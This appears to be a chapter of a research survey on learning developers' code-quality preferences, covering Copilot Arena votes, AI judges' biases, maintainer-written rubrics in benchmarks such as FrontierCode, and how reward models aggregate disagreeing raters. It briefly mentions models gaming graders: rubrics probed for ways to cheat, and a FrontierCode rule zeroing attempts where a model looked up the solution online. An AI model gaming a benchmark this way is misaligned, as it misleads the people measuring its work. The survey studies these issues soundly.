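When a programmer accepts one AI suggestion over another, they make a judgment about code. Reward models can learn from these choices, and recording them takes little effort compared with timing developers on maintenance work.

### Collecting choices while people work

For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It shows two completions from different models, one above the other, where the developer is typing. The developer presses tab to insert the upper one, presses shift+tab to insert the lower one, or keeps typing if neither is good. The extension waits until both completions are ready, so that speed doesn't affect the choice, and puts them in random order. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, a median of seven seconds after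 the completions appeared.

They chose the upper completion 86% of the time. Because the order was random, choices on merit alone would have split about evenly. Suppose that a share *a* of votes went to the upper completion regardless of its content and the rest were choices on merit:

a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.86, so a = 0.72

Only 28% of the votes would then reflect a judgment of the code. Because the order is random, the automatic votes wouldn't favour either model, but they would dilute real preferences. If careful users preferred one model's code 70% of the time, that model would get 56% of all votes, and measuring the difference equally well would take about 13 times as many votes. Chi and colleagues doubt that users pressed tab automatically, because users took a median of six seconds to accept the upper completion. But users may have spent that time reading only the upper one.

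*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar extension for edits. The developer highlights some code, writes an instruction and accepts one of two rewritten versions. Real instructions are often terse, such as "do not use R style, use python style" or a pasted error message. A third source of choices is Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous replies to their prompt and vote on which is better.

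### What a choice leaves out

A developer who votes after seven seconds is judging whether the code looks useful for the task at hand. Someone who needs an invoice total right away could accept version A or version B of the invoice code and never find out which was easier to change. Copilot Arena suggests measuring code persistence, meaning whether accepted code stays in the file, as future work. Even that measure would not distinguish good code from code that stays because developers are afraid to change it.

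The votes also come from whoever installs the tool, so they aren't necessarily expert judgments. One example file published from Copilot Arena starts by printing "Hello World", the traditional first exercise for beginners.

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) let users run both programs before voting, and collected 4,731 votes from longer conversations in which the code had run. Users could also vote separately on maintainability, but they had only just received the code, so they were predicting how maintainable it would be. *Themis* takes some of its more than 350,000 training preferences from commits, the recorded changes to real projects. Unlike a quick choice between two new answers, commits can show what developers thought worth improving after they had worked with the code.

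### Thirteen judges and three kinds of choice

If an AI judge could predict developers' choices, companies wouldn't need to collect more of them. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used a method called TRACE (Tool for Rubric Analysis in Code Evaluation) to test how well judges predict these choices, using about 500 from each of three sources.

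| | Completions | Edits | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Copilot Arena | EDIT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
| Median difference between the two answers | 5 lines | 9 lines | 123 lines |
| Choices kept | Only those where the user took the second completion | Those with two different edits and the surrounding code | Single requests for code, checked by hand |

Keeping only the votes for the completion shown second removes most of the inattentive votes. It also makes the sample unusual, since something must have led these users to read past the first suggestion. In chat, the two answers differ in so many ways that a vote can't show which difference mattered.

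The 13 judges all date from 2025 or earlier. Seven were general-purpose models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), four were language models trained specifically to judge, and two were reward models.

AI judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which is called position bias. Swapping the two answers reveals this bias, because a judge that favours the first position will change its choice, while one that prefers an answer for its content will pick it both times. The strength of the bias varies with the judge, the task and how hard the comparison is, according to research cited in *DIAL* (2026).

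Mittal and colleagues report two accuracy figures for each judge. The first covers only pairs on which the judge gave the same answer in both orders. The second appears to count a changed answer as wrong. GPT-5 scored 53.4% and 40.8% on edits. This implies that, out of every 100 pairs, it picked the user's choice in both orders about 41 times, picked the other edit in both orders about 36 times, and changed its answer or gave no valid one in the rest. A judge that flipped a coin each time would score 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

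The claim that the best judges were 6 to 18 points above chance fits the first measure. The second row of the table below gives an estimate of how often the best judge would match the user if it saw each pair once, in random order. This estimate is the strict score plus half of the changed answers.

| Matches with the user's choice | Completions | Edits | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, consistent answers only | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
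| Best judge, asked once (estimate) | 65% | 53% | 64% |
| Majority of human annotators | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 95% range for the annotators | 66–93% | 49–81% | 52–83% |

No judge was best on every task. Claude Sonnet 4 led on completions, and two of the specialised judges led the first row for edits and chat. Atla Selene 1, the leader on chat, gave consistent answers on only about 36% of the pairs, so its 67.4% score probably comes from the easier ones.

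### How well people predict the choice

The annotators judged only 30 pairs from each source, and their majority matched the user on 25 completions, 20 edits and 21 chat answers. The ranges in the table come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples better than the simpler one used above for METR's maintainers. With p for the share of matches, n = 30 and z = 1.96, it gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

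For edits, the range includes 50%, so the annotators may have done no better than guessing. The difference between completions and edits is only five pairs, which is too small to show that completions are easier to predict. Combining all three sources gives 66 matches out of 90, or 73%, with a range of 63% to 81%.

Mittal and colleagues report that the annotators beat the best judge by 22.5 points on completions, 15.9 on edits and 12.4 on chat, although the scores in their table give 19.7 for edits. These leads use the strict scores, which penalise a judge for changing its answer when the order is reversed, whereas the annotators presumably saw each pair in only one order. Against a judge asked once, the annotators' lead would be about 19, 13 and 6 points. With 30 pairs, the 6-point lead on chat is too small to distinguish from chance.

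### Criteria that people and judges weigh differently

To find out why judges and users disagreed, Mittal and colleagues first listed criteria that might affect the choice. GPT-4o described how the two answers differed in batches of pairs from each source, and three engineers explained their preferences on 30 pairs from each source. A language model then merged these differences and reasons into ten criteria each for completions, edits and chat.

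GPT-5.1 scored every pair on each criterion: −1 if the first answer met it better, 1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal or if swapping the order changed the verdict. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

log(odds of choosing the second answer) = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

Each s is a pair's score on one criterion, and each β is that criterion's weight. The researchers fitted the equation separately to the users' choices and to each judge's, then compared the weights.

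GPT-5 gave less weight than users did to a completion's explicitness and clarity, a criterion that `user_count = len(users)` meets better than `uc = len(u)`. Being the clearer completion multiplies an answer's odds of winning by some factor. GPT-5's weight was 0.50 lower than the users', so its factor was e^(−0.50) ≈ 61% of theirs. GPT-5 also gave more weight than users did to whether the code's logic matched the expected behaviour. In one pair, the user chose a completion that spelled out the starting case of a calculation, while five of the eight judges with consistent answers preferred a more minimal version.

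In chat, AI judges gave too much weight to detailed explanations of the code, whereas users preferred shorter ones. The judges also undervalued answers adapted to the user's field. For edits, they tended to undervalue clear and explicit code, although one specialised judge, Skywork Critic, overvalued it.

A single correction would therefore not work everywhere. Telling a judge to reward clarity might bring it closer to users on completions and edits, but in chat it could make the judge favour the long explanations that users dislike. Users' preferences also depend on the product. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared users with three AI judges on 500 pairs of complete data analyses. Users chose the report with more pages about 11 points more often than the judges did, and the one with more figures 13 points more often. The judges put more emphasis on validation and statistical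 support. Preferences also vary by task within completions. In the Copilot Arena votes, 31% of the win rates between models changed substantially when the task changed from algorithm problems to web or server code, but only 7% did when the language changed from Python to another.

The evidence for individual criteria is weaker than the overall result. Mittal and colleagues found significant gaps on eight criteria when they pooled the judges. But they compared every judge with the same human weights, estimated from about 500 choices, so an error in one human weight would look like a bias that all the judges shared. They also list 35 significant gaps between a single judge and the users. With 13 judges and 30 criteria, there were 390 such comparisons, and about 20 would pass a 95% test by chance if no real differences existed. GPT-5.1 assigned the clarity scores, which hardly changed when it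 repeated the task (a correlation of 0.91), but the developers might have scored the same code differently.

### Newer judges

Newer models are not clearly better judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes and the readability of Java methods. None consistently did better than the older judges from the original studies, which included GPT-4. These tasks use ratings, not choices between answers. GPT-5.5 also predates GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest current models might do better.

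He and colleagues also corrected an unfair comparison between AI judges and people. Researchers often compare an AI judge with the median of several people's ratings, which removes much of the noise, but compare people with one another's individual ratings. He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others. By this measure, the best judge from each original study scored below people overall. GPT-4-turbo had seemed to beat people on disputed summaries, but a human rater put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage.

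The readability data came from the nine students who rated code methods for Scalabrino and colleagues. According to He and colleagues, the students' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.23, which is close to the agreement in other readability studies.

Better procedures have helped more than newer models. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model from 2025, to predict 3,785 of the BigCodeArena votes. Asked directly to choose the first answer, the second or a tie, it was right 60.4% of the time, compared with a third for uniform guessing. Accuracy rose to 66.3% when the researchers had it compare the answers on one criterion at a time, discarded any verdict that changed when the answers were swapped, and gave it written guidance about where judges and users had disagreed on other examples. Methods that scored each answer separately against a list of criteria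 did worse than asking directly, at 48% to 55%.

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) report in *Trace2Eval* that an AI judge reached human-level agreement on several of 11 quality dimensions after they repeatedly refined its instructions. They had first refined the human annotators' instructions until the annotators agreed well with each other. The judge therefore had to apply a negotiated standard, which is easier than predicting a stranger's choice between two answers.

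### What the ceiling means for a reward model

The annotators' results give a rough idea of how well any model could do. Suppose that one answer in each pair is the majority's favourite, and that each developer independently picks it with probability c. A majority of three then picks it with probability m = 3c² − 2c³, and matches another developer's choice with probability

mc + (1 − m)(1 − c)

With c = 0.8, this gives 74%, close to the annotators' combined 73%. Two developers would agree on 68% of pairs, somewhat more than the 61% estimated for two second-year students in Virginia, perhaps because one of the AI answers is sometimes plainly wrong. A reward model could match at most 80% of users' choices, by always picking the favourite. Because the sample is small, this ceiling could be anywhere from about 72% to 85%. The calculation also uses the same c for every pair, though real pairs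 vary in how clear the favourite is.

More votes of the same kind may therefore do little to improve a reward model that already predicts 75% of such choices correctly. Whether anything else would help depends on why people fail to predict each other's choices.

One possible reason is missing context. The user knows what the program is for, what the rest of the project looks like and what they plan to write next, but annotators and judges see only part of this. Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting votes rose from 54.6% to 63.8% when it received the results of running the code, which the voters had seen. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 55.0% to 71.8% on diagrams, where the output is easy to see, but only from 52.0% to 57.9% on general problem solving. Two of the 15 models tested became much less accurate, so the extra information doesn't help every model. To the extent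 that missing context is the cause, trainers could exceed the 80% by recording more of what the user knew.

If taste is the cause, more context about the project won't be enough, and the model would also need to know who is asking. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, with pairwise agreement between 0.48 and 0.75. The AI judge agreed most closely with the expert who agreed most with the other two. A judge that doesn't know who is asking works better for developers near the consensus than for others, and its average accuracy doesn't show the difference.

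Noise in the votes lowers the highest score any model can reach on a test made of them. It does less harm to training, unless careless votes favour one kind of code. Mittal and colleagues didn't have users judge the same pair twice, and they didn't give the annotators access to the whole project, so their human benchmark can't show how much of the remaining error a better reward model could remove.

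## Maintainers' standards written down as grading criteria

When developers hold different standards, their average opinion may match nobody's. A company can avoid averaging by having one person per project set the standard and write it down as a rubric. The maintainer of one project can then require version A of the invoice code while the maintainer of another requires version B. A coding model can satisfy both if it can infer from each project's code and instructions which standard applies.

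### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published a large test of this kind in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are short, so a model has to use the code and the project's guidelines to work out much of what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would.

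The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and marks it as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a fault that would stop them from merging the patch. A non-blocker is a lesser matter, such as a lapse in style. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise,

score = weight of the criteria the patch meets / total weight

Language models do part of the grading, but wherever possible the maintainers use checks that give the same answer every time.

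| What a criterion covers | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs tests, which a language model can adapt to the names used in the patch |
| Useful new tests | Runs the patch's own tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| No damage to the project | Runs the project's build and style checks |
| Scope | Limits which files, and how many lines, the patch may change |
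| Code quality | Has an AI judge compare the patch with a written requirement |

Adapting the tests avoids the naming problem that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

### Two patches with the same output

One task comes from a C++ program that prints warnings in many places. The model has to write a helper called LOG_WARNING and use it throughout the program. The helper adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to standard error (the output channel for problems). Some warnings run over several lines, and this shortened example shows two ways to handle them.

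```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second, which fails a blocker and so scores zero. Lu and colleagues explain that this version assumes LOG_WARNING will always print to standard error. If someone later changes the helper to write to a log file, the accepted version will send the whole message there, but the rejected version will send only the first line and still print the rest to standard error.

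This is more than a matter of taste, because the reason is a forecast that anyone could check by making that change. But a maintainer could accept the forecast and still merge the patch, since the repair would take a minute. How severe the maintainer considers the problem can greatly change the FrontierCode score. Suppose a patch fails only this criterion, which carries 10% of the weight. It scores 90% if the maintainer calls the criterion a non-blocker and 0% if they call it a blocker.

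### One author for each standard

Cognition checked the rubrics in several ways. Each author explained the reason for every criterion, then tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong patch. They also wrote a valid patch that took a different approach, to see whether the rubric would wrongly reject it. Devin looked for further ways to cheat. The author then wrote four solutions of varying quality to confirm that their scores spread out between 0% and 100%. Finally, an experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed the task.

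These checks help a rubric express its author's judgment accurately, but they don't show whether another maintainer of the same project would have written similar criteria. Lu and colleagues report no figure for agreement between maintainers of one project, and with 20-odd authors for 36 projects, most projects probably had only one. They also report a false positive rate 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark, but this doesn't measure agreement about quality either, because they define a false positive as a wrong solution that passes.

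They also say that a project would approve any patch that meets its criteria. Cognition could test this by giving a second maintainer of each project a mixture of passing and failing patches, without the scores, and counting how often the maintainer's decisions matched the scores. Many probably wouldn't match, since METR's maintainers sent back about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

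### Current scores

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In the benchmark's next version, 1.1, a model scores zero on any attempt in which it looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with new tasks from 55% more projects.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | Drop in points |
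|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, because the new tasks have 43% more blockers. As a rough guide, if we treat the scores as pass rates and assume that a model clears each blocker independently, with the same chance as before, a pass rate of p becomes p^1.43. Opus 5.5 would fall from 54.6% to about 42%, slightly below its actual score. Kimi K3 would fall from 44.2% to about 31%, but it actually scored 17.7%. For the weaker models, the tasks themselves must also have become harder. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on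 average, and some new criteria require thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the instructions don't mention.

In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition attributes this to stricter auditing, which often revealed subtle faults in the merged code and in one case a security hole. Changes to the tasks may also explain some of the difference, because the maintainers built some of the original tasks from several patches or free-form requests. A maintainer with 40 hours to spend on a task can require more than the project did when it merged the patch. A score for experienced human contributors under the same rules would make the models' 45.5% easier to interpret.

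Cognition, which sells coding models, keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't inspect the criteria. But Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* provides some outside checking, since it includes the testing firm's own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks.

### An expert's patch as the yardstick

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, drawn mostly from patches by engineers who had made at least 100 changes to the same project. A model's patch has to pass six checks. Two check correctness, one with prepared tests and the other with tests that an AI agent writes to fit the particular solution. The other four are a rubric for the task, a check for unnecessary code, a check that the patch follows the project's practices, and a comparison with a patch that an expert wrote for the same task.

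Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the last two, and Snorkel AI averages their scores. The models compare the patches on qualities such as economy, approach and craftsmanship, and check whether the new code uses the project's own style, libraries and patterns. A patch needs to score above 2 out of 5, so it doesn't have to equal the expert's. Snorkel AI says it calibrated this threshold against human reviewers.

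The last column of the table is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model (November 2026) | Correct | Correct and passes the taste checks | Share of correct patches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

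More than a third of the leading model's correct patches therefore fail on quality. With 100 tasks, the 2.5-point gap between the top two models is too small to show which is better. GPT-5.6 Terra's high share doesn't necessarily mean it writes better code, because it solves fewer tasks and may succeed mainly on tasks with less to get wrong.

When experts disagree, grading against one expert's patch favours that expert's view. If the expert split the invoice calculation into four functions, an AI judge might mark down a patch like version A for its approach, even though another senior engineer on the project might have preferred it. The low threshold gives some protection against this.

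The choice of judges also matters because AI judges tend to prefer answers from models in their own family. One judge here comes from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI, and those two companies also make the top nine models once the taste checks count. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks fifth on correctness but tenth with the taste checks included. The judges' bias may explain that drop, or Gemini's code may be worse, since it also fell well behind the leaders on FrontierCode 2.0. A judge from a third company would help to show which explanation is right.

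### Three experts reviewing the criteria

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had several experts review each rubric. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Their benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which a model has to improve the structure of existing code without changing what it does. An engineer wrote each task with a reference solution and a rubric, and a separate team reviewed the task. Three other experts then examined it independently, and the researchers removed any criterion that at least two of them called invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

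This vote protects models from one author's more unusual demands. But it is a weaker test than asking the three experts to write their own criteria, because a reviewer can find a requirement acceptable without thinking it important. A criterion also stays in the rubric if only one expert objected to it.

Refactoring tasks show why tests are not enough. Each task has 18 tests on average, which check that the program still behaves as before and that any new interface works. A model could pass many of them while leaving the old, duplicated code in place. The rubrics, with about 17 criteria per task, check whether the model removed the duplication, deleted unused code and avoided bad practices. Most models would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks if graded on tests alone, but their pass rates on the mandatory criteria were about 15 to 40 points lower. The best overall refactoring score in May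 2026 was 48.6%, by Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own coding tool, though newer models have been released since.

### From a score to a reward

These benchmarks measure finished models. A company that wants to train a model on written criteria has to turn the grades into rewards. In one common method, the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Take four attempts scored by FrontierCode's rule:

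| Attempt | Result | Score | Score minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails a test | 0 | −0.375 |
| 2 | Correct, but fails a design blocker | 0 | −0.375 |
| 3 | Passes the blockers, misses several other criteria | 0.6 | +0.225 |
| 4 | Passes the blockers, misses one small criterion | 0.9 | +0.525 |

Training would discourage the second attempt as strongly as the first, even though the second one's code works. Unwritten criteria would have no direct influence. If all four attempts failed a blocker, they would score zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

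Training on maintainers' own rubrics is hard because the rubrics take so long to write. At 40 hours per task, 10,000 training tasks would take 400,000 hours, or roughly 200 years of one person's work. Scale AI's *Agentic Rubrics* (2026) instead has an AI agent explore the project and write a checklist for each task. A language model then scores patches against the checklist without running any tests. The researchers used the scores to choose the best of several patches, but trainers could also use them as rewards. The rubric would then contain an AI system's guess at the project's standards, which no maintainer would have approved. The Qwen Team has already trained on rubrics.

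Cognition's own recent training uses a simpler reward. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives it as

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts at each level of effort. The checks that determine S could include quality requirements, but the formula doesn't distinguish an adequate patch from an excellent one. Cognition also used earlier versions of SWE-2 to help make its automatic checks stricter over repeated rounds.

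SWE-2, which started from Kimi K3, still improved on maintainers' criteria, scoring 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on version 2.0. It gained similar amounts on two other coding benchmarks, so the improvement may reflect general skill rather than a better sense of quality. A single failed blocker means a score of zero, so a model can gain a lot on FrontierCode by making fewer outright mistakes.

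### What written criteria miss

A rubric can only reward what its author managed to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much that leaves out. They collected real decisions about texts in seven fields, from mathematics to humour, and compared three ways of predicting them:

- Programs check properties that a computer can test, such as whether a patch makes a failing test pass.
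- Written criteria add requirements in ordinary language, such as "the change has a single purpose", which an AI judge scores.
- A full model learns directly from the texts and the decisions, with the scores on the criteria as additional information.

Language models proposed most of the criteria after seeing examples of texts that people had accepted or rejected. The researchers then measured each predictor's AUC, here the chance of ranking an accepted item above a rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share that the written criteria miss is

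(AUC of full model − AUC with written criteria) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

The last column below is calculated from the study's figures for software.

| Decision | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project merged the patch (GitHub) | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Asker accepted the answer (Stack Overflow) | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 12% |
| Answer won a reward (Stack Overflow) | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 8% |
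| Users voted for the answer (Stack Overflow) | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 8% |
| Solution matched the official approach (programming contests) | 0.743 | 0.734 | 0.737 | Almost none |

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions, so those decisions concern explanations as well as code. The contest task measures similarity to an official solution, which isn't really a preference. Only the first row concerns the approval that coding models are supposed to get.

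The percentages describe only the part of the decisions that the full model could predict. Its AUC for merged patches was 0.692, so most of what determines a merge is outside all three predictors. The other factors include timing and priorities, which decided many of the OpenStack and Qt reviews, as well as individual taste and noise.

### Why the gap need not be tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what people know but can't put into words. An experienced maintainer might recognise a good patch without being able to say why, and a model trained on enough decisions might learn to do the same. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that their gaps measure tacit knowledge. They tested other explanations, and none closed the gaps across the seven fields.

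One possibility is that the search missed some useful criteria. To estimate how many, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals in a new catch already carry tags from earlier catches, few remain uncounted. Similarly, if most newly proposed criteria have come up before, the search is nearly complete. The estimate is

value still missing ≈ gain from the last round × new share / (1 − new share)

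If the last round raised the AUC by 0.006 and 40% of its proposals were new, further searching would add about 0.006 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.004. For merged patches, the extra rounds raised the AUC only from 0.631 to 0.638. But the researchers didn't run them for the Stack Overflow tasks, so better criteria might still close the smaller gaps on those tasks.

The AI judge might also apply good criteria badly. Spangher and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would raise the AUC by at most 0.031 on any task. They report that this gain never fully closed a gap, but 0.031 is as large as the biggest gap on Stack Overflow.

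The 28% for merged patches has more serious problems. The researchers mark it as provisional because they trained that full model differently from the others and limited it to short extracts, although most patches were longer. The model may also have learned to recognise which project a patch came from. Some projects merge nearly every patch and others very few. In a sample of 44,751 patches, a project's usual acceptance rate predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.632 for the programs and written criteria together.

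In an earlier version of the analysis, a model trained directly on merge decisions scored 0.749, but this was misleading. The score fell to 0.584 when the researchers retrained the model and tested it only on projects it had not seen. Written criteria scored 0.596 on unseen projects in a later, larger sample. These figures give no sign that direct training taught the model a standard of quality that carries over between projects.

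The software tasks also don't fit the study's general finding. Across all seven fields, gaps tended to be wider when more people took part in the decision, which would make sense if the missing part were a shared culture. In software, the gap was smallest for votes on answers, which many people cast, and for rewards, which one person gives. It was largest for merges, which a few maintainers decide.

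Within a single project, written criteria predict which patches are merged slightly better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.577. The most useful criteria were whether a patch included tests, whether those tests matched the changed code, and whether the patch handled dependencies on other software properly. A rubric like FrontierCode's, in which a maintainer describes what one project requires for one task, might predict merges better than these general criteria, but nobody has yet measured how well such rubrics do.

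### Choosing by the written criteria

If written criteria leave out part of what people want, rewarding a model heavily for meeting them could make it worse at the rest. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Spangher and colleagues studied cases where people had chosen among several human-written texts, such as answers to one question. In 13 of 16 tasks across the fields, the text the full model ranked highest matched the human choice more often than the text that scored highest on the criteria did.

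They then had language models write 18 new answers to each of many prompts, added answers written by people, and ranked the same set with both the full model and the criteria. On average, the full model's top-ranked answer was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked answer was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. A random answer would average the 50th. Choosing by the full model therefore did better on the criteria's ranking than choosing by the criteria did on the full model's.

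This is a reason to worry about training on rewards based only on a checklist, but the evidence is indirect. No person judged the new answers, so the full model's ranking stands in for human preference. The full model also receives the scores on the criteria, so its top-ranked answer is likely to do well on them. Coarse grading could also contribute, because if a checklist gives many answers nearly full marks, the one it ranks first is almost arbitrary and will often rank low by any other standard. The researchers selected from existing answers and didn't train a model on either ranking, so the size of the effect in training is unknown.

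Training directly on merge decisions would avoid the limits of a checklist, but the data would include clues unrelated to code quality. In the GitHub data before cleaning, about 86% of all patches had been merged, but only 7% of those with "do not merge" in the title. A reward model could therefore predict these decisions accurately without reading any code.

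## Whose preferences a model learns when developers disagree

When one maintainer writes a rubric, the model learns that maintainer's standard. Most other training data combine many people's judgments, and how trainers combine them helps determine which developers get the code they prefer.

### From many choices to one score

Trainers usually fit a reward model to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each piece of code a single score, u, and assumes that

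P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

Two pieces of code with equal scores should each win half the time, and one that leads by a point should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so if 60% of choices go to version A of the invoice code, it gets a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points whether developers have firm but differing preferences or are all nearly indifferent.

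When developers disagree, a reward model trained on their choices gives the majority's favourite the higher score if there are two options, but may not score it highest if there are three. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. They proved that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by adding up the shares of voters who prefer it to each of its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair equally often.

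Suppose raters compare three designs for the invoice code. Design A is one function, design B splits it into four, and design C splits it into a dozen tiny methods. Sixty per cent of raters want as few pieces as possible, so they rank the designs A, B, C. The other 40% like small functions but think design C goes too far, so they rank them B, C, A.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total |
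|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Design B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Design C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

This reward model gives design B the highest score, although 60% of developers prefer A to B. Its fitted scores imply that 58% would prefer B to A. If design C had been left out of the comparisons, A would have scored highest.

B wins because design C, which nobody ranks first, was among the options. B is arguably a fair compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice, but the trainers did not set out to find one. The result also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C, A wins again. The options are often a model's own outputs, so a model that frequently writes code like design C would help B beat A even if no developer's preferences changed.

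Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, if slightly more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but a company might have one if its library appears in the answers.

The problem is much smaller if the disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when random error affects every option in the same way, the fitted scores rank the options by their average value to raters. Stable differences in taste are harder to handle, partly because a choice doesn't record how much it matters to the person choosing. Imagine that 60% of developers find comments a slight nuisance, while the other 40% are new to the code and can't follow it without them. The choices favour uncommented code by 60 to 40, just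 as they would if nobody cared much. No method that learns only from such choices can always identify the option with the highest average value.

### From a majority to near-uniformity

Training by imitation and training on a reward affect a minority's style differently. If 60% of the functions in public code look like version A and 40% like version B, and nothing indicates which to expect, a model trained by imitation learns to write both in roughly those proportions. A model trained to maximise a reward does best by always writing whichever version scores higher.

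Trainers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which slows this down. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best balance between reward and penalty is

new odds of version A = old odds × exp((u(A) − u(B)) / β)

Suppose the coding model initially writes version A 60% of the time, and the reward model scores A 0.41 points higher than the alternative. With β at 1, training raises version A's share to 69%. With β at 0.1, it raises the share to 99%. A reward model can therefore represent a divided population accurately and still train a coding model to write the majority's version almost every time.

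### Who supplies the judgments

The population in these calculations depends on the training method.

| Training target | Whose judgment it contains | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | People who publish their code | Deadlines, habits and copying |
| A merged patch | Its author and reviewers | The project's needs at the time |
| Paid comparisons | Raters working for a supplier | The instructions they receive |
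| Accepted suggestions | The product's users, especially heavy ones | Speed, convenience and routine |
| A maintainer's rubric | One maintainer, sometimes with reviewers | How well they can put their standard into words |
| Laboratory guidelines | Staff at an AI company | The impression the company wants its product to make |
| An AI judge's scores | People whose judgments trained the judge | The judge's own biases |

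The merged patch gives the most influence to a single person. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, started from about 11 million merged pull requests on GitHub, selected ones that fixed a reported bug, and had a model attempt the same fixes. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. Any other answer earned a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its text matched the merged patch. They used a standard text-matching tool in Python, which calculates

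similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

Suppose the merged patch gives members their 10% discount with the line `total = total * 0.9`.

| Line the model writes | Result | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `total = total * 0.9` | Correct | 1.00 |
| `total *= 0.9` | Correct | 0.71 |
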